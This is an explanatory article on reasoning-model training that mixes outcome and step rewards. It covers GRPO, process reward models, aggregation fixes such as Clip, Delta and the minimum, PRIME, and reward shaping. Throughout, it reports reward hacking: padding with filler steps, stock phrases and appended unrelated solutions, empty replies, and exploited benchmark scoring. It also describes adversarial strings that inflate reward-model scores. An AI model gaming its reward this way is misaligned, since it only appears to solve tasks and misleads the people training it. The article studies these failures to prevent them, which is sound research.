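# Combining process and outcome signals in reasoning training

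## How reasoning models are rewarded, for answers and for steps

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Such models gain much of their skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts with high rewards more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. A process reward depends on the steps of the reasoning trace. Researchers have been choosing between the two since at least 2022, when Uesato and colleagues tried both on grade-school maths problems. A hybrid scheme is any training method that uses both kinds of signal. People combine them because each has a known way of going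 wrong when used alone.

### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the texts it may write. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Training can only raise or lower these probabilities, so it can't directly give the model a better method of doing fractions.

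Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils the update down to a product of two terms, which for a whole solution looks like this:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the text the model wrote, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model writes $y$ given $x$. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. Rewards affect the model through $\Psi$, a number for how good $y$ was. A positive $\Psi$ makes the model more likely to write $y$ again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

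The Chinese company DeepSeek described an influential outcome-based recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The prompt for its R1-Zero model asked for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each question. One reward was for correctness, which a program judged by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the submitted code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for putting the tags in place. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Outcome rewards therefore work, and any argument for adding a process signal has to take that into account.

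R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. A trace is legible if a person can read and follow it, and faithful if it matches what the model goes on to do and why. A legible trace can have little to do with how the model got its answer. Neither property affects a reward that depends only on the answer.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its recipe for $\Psi$ is simple. The policy writes a group of $G$ solutions to the same question, and these earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Solution $i$ then gets the group-relative advantage

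$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A solution counts as good only in comparison with its siblings. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second large model that predicts how much reward to expect. In GRPO the group mean does that job for free.

The formula has two consequences that matter for hybrid schemes. First, an outcome reward gives every token of a solution the same advantage, so, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, GRPO has no explicit way to credit one step and blame another. Second, the learning signal depends on how rewards vary within the group. If all the solutions are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the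 time. If only one solution out of 16 is right, it is reinforced very strongly however it reached the answer, with an advantage of about +3.9, compared with about −0.26 for each wrong one.

GRPO also limits how much the policy changes in two ways. It clips the update so that one batch of samples can't move a token's probability too far. It also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities diverge from those of a reference model, a fixed earlier version of the same model. A coefficient, usually written $\beta$, sets the weight of this penalty. DeepSeek's own recipe replaces the reference model with a newer version from time to time.

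### Where step scores come from

An outcome reward for a maths problem needs only an answer key. A process reward needs a judgment on every step, and people are too slow to supply one for each of the many thousands of solutions that a training run produces. The usual substitute is a process reward model, or PRM: a second model that somebody has trained or prompted to score each reasoning step. In the plainest version, annotators mark each step of some sample solutions as correct (1) or incorrect (0), and the PRM learns to predict the mark. If $y_i$ is the mark on step $i$ and $p_i$ is the PRM's estimate of the probability that the step is correct, training minimises

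$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

over the annotated solutions. The PRM then reads a new solution, with its steps marked off by line breaks or tags, and returns a number for each step.

Human step labels are expensive. PRM800K, the best-known human-labelled set, took 800,000 step labels to cover 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). Many teams therefore generate labels automatically, and what a label means then depends on how they do it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that record whether a step is correct in itself from labels that record its value, roughly the chance of reaching the right answer from that point on. A step can be correct without bringing the model any closer to an answer, for example when it only copies out the question.

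PRMs also make many mistakes. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a maths solution, Rahman and colleagues' best PRM scored 67.5 out of 100, against 61.9 for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. The score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. They also noticed that a checker with the answer key tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and to fail sound steps when it was wrong. A process signal built on that checker's labels therefore partly judges steps by the final answer, as an outcome signal does.

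### Four solutions to one problem

An invented example illustrates how the schemes differ. A model is asked to write 16/64 in lowest terms, and the right answer is 1/4. It writes four solutions, and a PRM scores each step between 0 and 1.

Solution A is sound. It notes that 16 divides both numbers, carries out the two divisions, and writes 1/4. Solution B has the same first two steps but writes the final fraction upside down, as 4/1. Solution C correctly states that dividing top and bottom by the same number leaves a fraction unchanged. It then invalidly strikes out the digit 6 from both 16 and 64, which leaves 1/4. Solution D starts with the same statement as C, subtracts 10 from top and bottom, and reduces 6/54 to 1/9. It then restates the problem seven times. Each restatement is accurate, so each one gets a high score.

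| Solution | Step scores | Answer | Outcome reward | Outcome-only advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, right | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| B: sound until a last slip, wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 4/1 | 0 | −1 |
| C: flawed, right by luck | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| D: flawed, padded, wrong | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, then seven at 0.95 | 1/9 | 0 | −1 |

The advantages in the last column follow from the formula. The rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so the right answers get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get −1. (This divides by the number of solutions when computing the standard deviation. Software that divides by one less gets ±0.87, and the argument is the same.)

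Training on the outcome alone therefore reinforces C as strongly as A. C's step of striking out the sixes gets the same +1 as A's division by 16. B and D both get −1, although B was correct except for one slip and D had gone wrong by its second step.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Real models also produce solutions like Solution C. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a physics question about two pairs of magnets. The picture showed the first pair with two south poles face to face, which repel, but the model took them to attract each other. It still chose the correct option, B, so an outcome reward would have given the response full credit.

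Outcome-only training can weed out a flawed method that is only occasionally lucky. Striking out matching digits gives the wrong result for nearly every fraction, so over thousands of problems the habit will mostly earn negative advantages and fade. This is probably a large part of why outcome-only training works as well as it does. It is less effective when a flawed method often reaches the right answer. Multiple-choice questions are the clearest case, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models the chance of a lucky answer as a mixture of random guessing and systematic preference. Adding wrong options reduces the guessing part but does little about systematic preference if those options are easy to rule out, because a model can then settle on the right option through bad reasoning without being penalized.

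The averaging argument is also weakest on hard problems, where a lucky solution may be the only correct one in its group, so that every faulty step in it receives an advantage of nearly +4. There is also some direct evidence of harm. On problems that mix text and images, *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that outcome-only training raised overall accuracy, but not accuracy counting only answers consistent with their reasoning.

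### High step scores without a solution

A PRM score for each step would separate A from C immediately. But training the policy on those scores causes a problem. When the scores are summed, A earns 2.7, C earns 1.4 and D earns 8.05.

Normalising the scores doesn't fix this. For process rewards, *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the mean of all step scores in the group from each score and divides by their standard deviation. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the solution. In the example, the tokens of A's first step get about +1.5 and those of D's first step get about +2.0. D's second step, which subtracts 10 from top and bottom, also gets +1.5 because seven well-scored restatements come after it. C's second step is equally bad but has no padding after it, so it gets −3.3. A policy trained on this signal alone would therefore learn to pad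 and to keep the mistake that came before the padding.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on maths problems, adding scores from a process reward model to a reward for the right answer. The model learned to write large numbers of short steps that did nothing. In one solution, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the last steps were just single words and an emoji. They scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the step scores were summed, so every extra step raised the total, which reached 146.42. The outcome reward was too small a share of the total to matter, and accuracy ended up below that of the same model trained on right answers only.

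Other step-based rewards have led to other shortcuts:

- With summed step scores in *Stop Summation* (2025), a model learned to produce steps of general reflection, which scored well, and to avoid steps that tried to solve anything and might be wrong.
- In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), part of the reward for a step was the chance of reaching the right answer from there. The model learned to open every solution with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which collects that reward without changing the chance.
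- A model trained by Rahman and colleagues attached an unrelated problem that it had already solved to the end of its solution. The PRM graded the attachment and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. When the reward included the fraction of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many tiny ones.

All of these are cases of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines specification gaming more broadly, as any case of satisfying an objective as written without achieving its purpose. Reward hacking is the kind of specification gaming in which the exploit targets the reward or the measurement.

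Outcome rewards can also be hacked, since a program can pass its tests without doing what it was written to do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark of tasks with software tools in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the V3 base model by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This result covers one model family on one benchmark, so it is at most suggestive of what outcome training does in general. An exact answer check on a maths problem still leaves much less to exploit than a learned judge of prose. DeepSeek said it kept learned reward models, both outcome-based and process-based, out of R1-Zero's training because it had found them susceptible to hacking in large runs.

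Combining signals doesn't remove the problem, as Gao's experiment suggests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a more recent training run whose reward added a correctness term to several terms for good behaviour. The training score held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly right answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The team suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off, but the collapse recurred after they doubled it. Truncation therefore can't fully explain the collapse. The most natural remaining explanation is the sum itself, since the behaviour terms were easier to earn than the correctness term.

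Step checking worked by itself in one study, by Rahman and colleagues. They had a PRM write out a check of every step and then give one yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, which they used as the reward. They used no answer key and set strict format rules to block the attachment trick. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, against 43.9% for the same model trained on answer checks. The verdict is worth at most 1 however long the solution is, so padding doesn't increase the reward. How a scheme turns step scores into a reward seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses them.

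### Where a process signal can enter

There are several ways to include a process signal in the reward. A training scheme can add step scores to the outcome reward, or reward a step only to the extent that it makes a right answer more likely. It can also make the step scores conditional on the result. For example, Posterior-GRPO, a code generation method from Liu and colleagues, adds the process reward only when the program is correct. Other rewards concern the writing more than the logic. DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, with an added reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the intended language.

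A training scheme can also use step scores to select training samples rather than add them to the reward. PROF, another method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, keeps correct solutions with high step scores and incorrect solutions with low ones, and discards the rest. When selecting correct solutions in the fraction example, it would favour A over C.

The KL penalty is a third route. It constrains the policy on every token of the trace, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the reference model writes in a way that people can follow, the penalty discourages the policy from drifting into writing that they can't. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty to give the policy more room to explore.

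Process supervision can come before any reward. In a cold start, developers train the model to imitate worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this for R1 with several thousand examples in a conversational style, after seeing how R1-Zero wrote. The examples can affect R1's style even if no later reward measures style, because the model starts reinforcement learning by sampling from what it learned through imitation.

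The last place is the structure of the task. Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks that one or more models solve separately and then combine. People can design the split, or a model can learn it from whether the combined result is right. For 16/64, one call to the model might look for a common factor and a second might divide by it, with only the final fraction graded. Striking out the sixes would not fit naturally into either call, even though no one has scored a step.

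## Adding step scores to the outcome reward

The simplest hybrid scheme adds the two signals together. A PRM scores each of the $n$ steps of a solution $y$, an aggregate such as the sum or the mean turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into one number, and that number joins the outcome reward with a weight $w$:

$$R(y) = r_{\text{out}}(y) + w \cdot \mathrm{agg}(s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

Here $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With step scores added, a wrong solution can receive some reward for its sound steps, and two right solutions can receive different rewards. Whether adding step scores helps depends mostly on how they are aggregated and on how well the PRM remains accurate while the policy trains against it.

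### Sum, mean and minimum

At a weight of 0.8, the four solutions to 16/64 earn these total rewards:

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, right | 3.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| B: sound until a last slip, wrong | 1.60 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| C: flawed, right by luck | 2.12 | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| D: flawed, padded, wrong | 6.44 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

When the step scores are summed, D gets the highest reward by a wide margin. GRPO would give D an advantage of +1.65 and would give A, the only solution with both sound reasoning and a right answer, −0.09. Training would therefore make A slightly less likely. With a lower weight, D needs more restatements to overtake A, but it still can, because each one adds another $0.95w$. D needs three restatements at a weight of 0.8 and 107 at 0.01. That is a lot of padding, but a model that can write thousands of tokens could produce it.

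The mean and minimum step scores can't exceed 1, so with any weight below 1, a wrong solution can't score as high as a correct one. A scores highest under both. But the mean puts D (0.64) above B (0.53), because D's seven accurate restatements raise its average despite its two bad steps. Gao and colleagues saw the same effect when they repeated the last sentence of a correct solution. With enough repetitions, the padded version had a higher length-normalised reward than the original.

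Using the minimum removes the dilution, since an extra good step can't raise the lowest score. It also discards information, because B and D now tie at 0.16 and the total doesn't reflect how much of B was sound. Training still reinforces C either way, with an advantage of +0.62 using the mean and +0.54 using the minimum. With the minimum, the weight would have to exceed about 2.9 to make C's advantage negative, and at that weight a wrong answer with clean steps would score higher than a right answer with one bad step.

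Lowering the weight also does less than one might expect if GRPO normalises the total. Suppose every solution in a group is wrong. The outcome reward is then 0 for all of them, and with $a_i$ for the aggregated step score of solution $i$,

$$A_i = \frac{w a_i - \mathrm{mean}(w a)}{\mathrm{std}(w a)} = \frac{a_i - \mathrm{mean}(a)}{\mathrm{std}(a)}$$

On problems that the model always gets wrong, the PRM alone determines the update, and its weight cancels, so even a small weight produces a full-strength update. In a group made up only of B and D, the mean would give D +1 and B −1. The model learns nothing from such groups in outcome-only training, so an accurate PRM could help most here, and a bad one can do the most damage.

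A trainer can avoid the cancellation by normalising the two signals separately and then adding the advantages. A weight on the second advantage would then keep its effect in every group. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) defined a combination of this kind, using scores for the whole trace's confidence, relevance and coherence instead of step scores.

### Why a fixed PRM fails under training

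A PRM learns from a fixed collection of labelled solutions and is most reliable on text that resembles them. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that text and toward solutions that the PRM overrates. These are among the highest-scoring solutions in a group, so each update makes them more likely to appear in the next batch. A type of solution that the PRM overrates can be too rare to affect its benchmark score and still become the policy's normal output after a few hundred updates.

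Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, tracked this during training by checking how well a PRM could tell the policy's right solutions from its wrong ones. A frozen PRM started with high accuracy and gradually lost it, while PRMs that they kept training on the policy's new solutions became more accurate. The visible symptoms are usually a quickly rising reward, increasingly repetitive text and falling accuracy, as *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes for an ordinary PRM.

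Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the process reward alone in *Reward Under Attack*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on AIME 2024 problems, with the score from one of two PRMs as the entire reward. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

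With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while true accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had reduced every solution to one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It contains no mistake, so its minimum score is perfect. Taking the minimum protects against padding, but it also rewards the policy for avoiding any claim that might be wrong.

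To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, the team had the trained policy solve new problems from AIME 2025, then reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. The average PRM score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so wording accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was so low that it is hard to attribute this part of the gain to better reasoning.

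Tests on ordinary solutions gave little warning of this, since the same kind of rewording lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. A 100-token string raised the small Skywork PRM's score from 0.305 to 0.924 on new problems, while the search failed completely on the Qwen PRM. Yet the policy exploited the Qwen PRM faster and more thoroughly. Resistance to tampering with existing solutions therefore seems to be poor evidence that a PRM is safe to train against.

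The experiment has limits. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems far beyond it, so accuracy had little room to rise under any reward. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. The reward also had no outcome term. Adding one would normally penalise one-sentence solutions, but this policy fails nearly every problem, so in most groups every solution would be wrong and the PRM alone would still determine the advantages.

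Runs that included an outcome term have also failed. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent trained with a fixed weight on the process reward had 44.1% of its attempts cut off before they delivered a result, compared with 0.3% when trained on the outcome reward alone. A plain blend of the two rewards also failed as the baseline in the study that introduced PROF, the sample-selection method.

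### Clipping and differencing the scores

In Gao and colleagues' experiment with summed step scores, a right answer was worth 5 and each step was worth up to 1. They proposed two fixes, both of which cap a solution's total reward from its steps.

The first, called Clip, replaces each step score with

$$\min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. A step that scores at or above the threshold earns nothing, and a worse one costs something. In the fraction example, with a threshold of 0.9 and the weight still at 0.8, the totals are 1.00 for A, −0.04 for C, −0.56 for B and −1.04 for D. D's restatements are now worthless, B is back above D, and C's advantage is close to neutral at +0.16. The weakness of Clip is that no step can ever earn more than zero, so a solution that skips its working pays no penalty. Only the outcome reward pushes the other way.

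The second repair, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the next step's score:

$$\tilde{s}_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & k < n-1 \\ s_{n-1} & k = n-1 \\ 0 & k = n \end{cases}$$

Since a step's credit includes all the rewards from there to the end of the solution, adding up the differences cancels everything except the first term, which leaves

$$w s_k + r_{\text{out}}$$

for every step but the last, and $r_{\text{out}}$ for the last. With raw sums, D's second step would get a credit of 5.72, most of it from the restatements that follow. With Delta it gets 0.16 however many follow. The sign is the opposite of what a progress reward uses, since a progress reward pays a step for raising the score. Delta only stops later steps from adding to the credit of earlier ones. Each restatement except the last still gets credit for its own score, so there is some local incentive to keep writing.

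Gao and colleagues tested the variants on the MATH benchmark with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained their PRM on automatic labels, which marked a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer.

| Training reward | MATH accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 |
| Outcome only | 30.58 |
| Outcome + summed step scores, after 1 pass over the data | 11.16 |
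| Outcome + normalised step scores, after 2 passes | 29.66 |
| Outcome + normalised step scores, after 5 passes | 12.36 |
| Outcome + Clip | 30.30 |
| Outcome + Delta | 30.68 |
| Outcome + Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The normalised version follows *DeepSeekMath*, and it looked almost harmless until it collapsed. A short trial could easily have missed that.

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but they added little to the outcome reward alone. Across six models, using both changed accuracy by −0.42 to +0.86 points compared with outcome-only training when the model always chose its most probable next token. When the model sampled its tokens at random, the gains were more consistent, between 0.4 and 1.8 points. All six were small models from 2024, and gains of this size don't make a strong case for using a PRM.

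The content of the added terms matters as much as their scale. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 small scoring programs and ranked them by how well a 3-billion-parameter model did after training with each. Adding the best ones to three basic rewards for format and correctness raised F1 on grade-school maths from 0.609 to 0.795, while adding five chosen at random lowered it to 0.047. They ranked the programs on the same test questions they used for the final score, so 0.795 is probably too high, but that can't explain why the random set did so badly.

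### Crediting only the worst step

*Stop Summation* builds the minimum into the way each step gets its credit. If step $m$ has the lowest score, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(s_t, \dots, s_n) & t \le m \\ 0 & t > m \end{cases}$$

The worst step and everything leading up to it share the lowest score, and whatever comes afterwards gets nothing. In practice the method approximates this by reweighting the scores and leaving the rest of the training code as it was:

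$$s_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-s_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(-s_j/T)}\; s_i$$

A low score gets a large share of the weight, and the sum of the $s_i^{*}$ approaches the minimum score as the temperature $T$ decreases. At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, the sum is 0.227 for D's first three steps and 0.229 with all seven restatements included, so the padding adds almost nothing.

The hybrid version adds the outcome signal to this return. Each token's advantage is the solution's outcome reward minus the other solutions' average outcome reward, plus the reweighted scores from that token onward, minus a baseline from the other solutions' process scores. A baseline that averaged over steps penalised solutions with many steps, and the model learned to write everything as one step, so the PRM gave each solution only one score.

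The team trained three models on about 8,000 maths problems. The outcome-only runs used the answers to all of them, the PRM-only runs used none, and the hybrid runs used the answers to about 800. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Outcome only | PRM only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
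| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Runs that summed the step scores instead of taking the minimum collapsed at training step 25, with or without the outcome reward. By step 80 their average was around 30, below the starting model's 39.5. Runs that took the minimum of the PRM's step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as the outcome-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

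The headline gain, from 48.3 to 53.3, is less reliable than it looks because nearly all of it comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5, a difference of nine problems. The average on the other four benchmarks rose from 45.3 to 46.0. The results also come from the best saved checkpoint of each run. The other two models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points, spread more evenly over the benchmarks, and those are probably better estimates. It is more impressive that the hybrid achieved its gains with a tenth of the answers.

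The minimum delayed reward hacking in the PRM-only runs but did not prevent it. One of these runs broke down at step 270, when the policy began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. *Stop Summation* attributes this to the PRM's architecture. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a PRM with human labels also learned to give empty or nonsensical responses. These responses disappeared when the human labels were replaced with labels from an unsupervised PRM and the training data stayed the same. The architecture may allow the exploit, but the labels seem to affect whether a policy finds it.

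In the *Stop Summation* experiments, the answers to 800 problems were enough to keep hybrid training stable. Doubling the process reward made it unstable again, and a run on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365. Long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers had started to appear at step 361, and the answer checker gave them full marks. Five updates later, the model was repeating itself everywhere. The team tried marking such solutions as wrong, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed. Because the outcome reward gave credit to repetitive solutions, an answer check can't be relied on to catch every exploit that a strong process signal encourages.

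### Updating the PRM during training

If a PRM fails because the policy moves away from its training data, an obvious remedy is to keep training it. Cui and colleagues do this without any new step labels, using a method called PRIME, which updates the PRM from outcome labels alone. It uses a construction from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), in which the reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for a token is how much more probable that model makes it than a reference model does:

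$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale. Summed over all the tokens of a solution, these rewards give a total, $r_\phi(y)$, and training fits the total to the answer check by minimising

$$-\big[\, r_{\text{out}} \log \sigma(r_\phi(y)) + (1 - r_{\text{out}}) \log(1 - \sigma(r_\phi(y))) \,\big]$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Nobody labels a step. Tokens that are typical of right solutions come to have positive rewards, and tokens typical of wrong ones come to have negative rewards.

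The reward model starts as a copy of the policy's starting model, which is also the reference, so every token reward is zero at first. For each batch, the policy writes several solutions to each problem, a checker grades the answers, the reward model updates on those grades, and the policy then updates on both signals. In the simplest version, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = r_{\text{out}}(y) + \sum_{s \ge t} r_\phi(y_s)$$

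This method also sums the rewards, which would be dangerous with a fixed PRM because padded wrong solutions could collect high totals. Here, if that begins to happen, the next update of the reward model lowers those totals. Cui and colleagues also point out that the token rewards fit the definition of potential-based shaping, which adds rewards for progress without changing the best policy.

They tested PRIME with four reinforcement learning algorithms, for 240 steps each, on seven maths and coding benchmarks. With their preferred algorithm, RLOO, which compares each solution with the average of the others for the same problem, the mean score was 41.0 with PRIME and 36.9 with the outcome reward alone. The gain was smaller with GRPO, from 36.1 to 37.8. Each training step took about 28% longer, but PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it took roughly half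 the time. A reward model that started as an unmodified copy of the policy also did much better than one first trained on 500,000 extra examples. They suspect that the copy is better suited to the policy's own text, which fits the idea that fixed PRMs fail because of a mismatch with the policy.

When training skipped the supervised stage and started from a base model, progress was fast but levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because the solutions became too alike. *Stop Summation* lists the PRIME model at 48.9 on its five benchmarks, barely above the 48.3 of its own outcome-only run from the same base model. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a well-tuned outcome-only baseline might close much of the gap.

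PRIME also learns from labels that miss invalid steps when the final answer is right. Solution C has the right answer, so the reward model learns from it as a success, and the step that strikes out the sixes gains credit. As in outcome-only training, only problems where the trick fails can correct this. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) makes the related criticism that the quality of PRIME's token rewards depends on how well the reward model learns during the run, whereas a PRM trained on step correctness provides information about individual steps from the start.

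Token rewards learned from one grade per solution are also noisy. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work in which such rewards fit the training data as well as an explicit PRM but often generalise poorly. The noise seems to matter more in long interactions. For multi-turn agents, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found that PRIME's token rewards destabilised training and that scoring whole steps worked better. Merging those step rewards into the episode reward still beat outcome-only training, but by less than computing a separate advantage for each step did.

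## Rewarding progress toward the answer

A PRM trained on correctness labels gives D's restatements high scores because each one is accurate. A progress reward instead measures how much a step changed the chance of reaching the right answer. Restating the problem doesn't change that chance, so it gets no reward.

The two measures can also disagree about bad steps. C strikes out the sixes, which is invalid but leaves 1/4, and almost any continuation from there gives the right answer. The step would therefore get a low correctness score but a high progress reward. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, object to training PRMs on estimated chances of success because they found that these estimates reward some incorrect steps. The estimates also depend on which model continues from a step, although whether the step is correct shouldn't.

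### The shaping theorem

Rewards for progress, and their failures, long predate reasoning models. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to circle the starting point, collecting the reward on part of every lap.

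Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$, and pays for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For a language model, the state is the problem plus everything written so far. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They proved that adding $F$ to the original reward leaves the best policy unchanged for any potential.

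The proof is short. Suppose a solution passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. Its extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Such a sum is said to telescope. Now set the potential of every finished solution to zero. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the problem and not on anything the policy wrote. Every policy's expected reward on that problem shifts by the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still best. The same argument works from any halfway state $s$, where every possible continuation shifts by $-\Phi(s)$. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses this derivation for a reward that pays robots for progress on a manipulation task. As for the cyclist, a full lap ends at the potential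 where it began and earns nothing (with $\gamma = 1$).

The theorem allows any potential, but some speed up learning more than others. Klassen points out that a good one approximates the best total reward obtainable from each state. When the only reward is 1 for a right answer, that total is a chance of success. In practice people use the chance of success of some particular model. Suppose the policy's chances on 16/64 are as follows, with $\gamma = 1$ and the outcome reward paid on the last step:

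| Solution | Chance of success before each step | Reward for each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, right | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | +0.3, +0.1, +0.1 | +0.5 |
| B: sound until a last slip, wrong | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | +0.3, +0.1, −0.9 | −0.5 |
| C: flawed, right by luck | 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | +0.1, +0.3, +0.1 | +0.5 |
| D: flawed, padded, wrong | 0.5, 0.6, 0.1, then 0 | +0.1, −0.5, −0.1, then seven at 0 | −0.5 |

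D's restatements get zero reward, and its worst step, subtracting 10 from top and bottom, gets most of the penalty. B's two sound steps get positive rewards, and its error gets -0.9. But C's invalid step gets +0.3, as much as A's best step.

### Why shaping cancels in GRPO

Each total in the table is the outcome reward minus 0.5, the chance of success at the start. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1, the same as without shaping. Adding a correct shaping reward to the total for a whole solution therefore has no effect on ordinary GRPO, whatever the weight or the quality of the potential.

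If such a scheme does change the results, the cause may be that finished solutions have a nonzero potential. $\Phi(s_T)$ then remains after the subtraction and acts as a bonus for how the solution ends. With the latest PRM score as the potential, this bonus would be 0.95 for D, which ends on an accurate restatement, and 0.2 for B.

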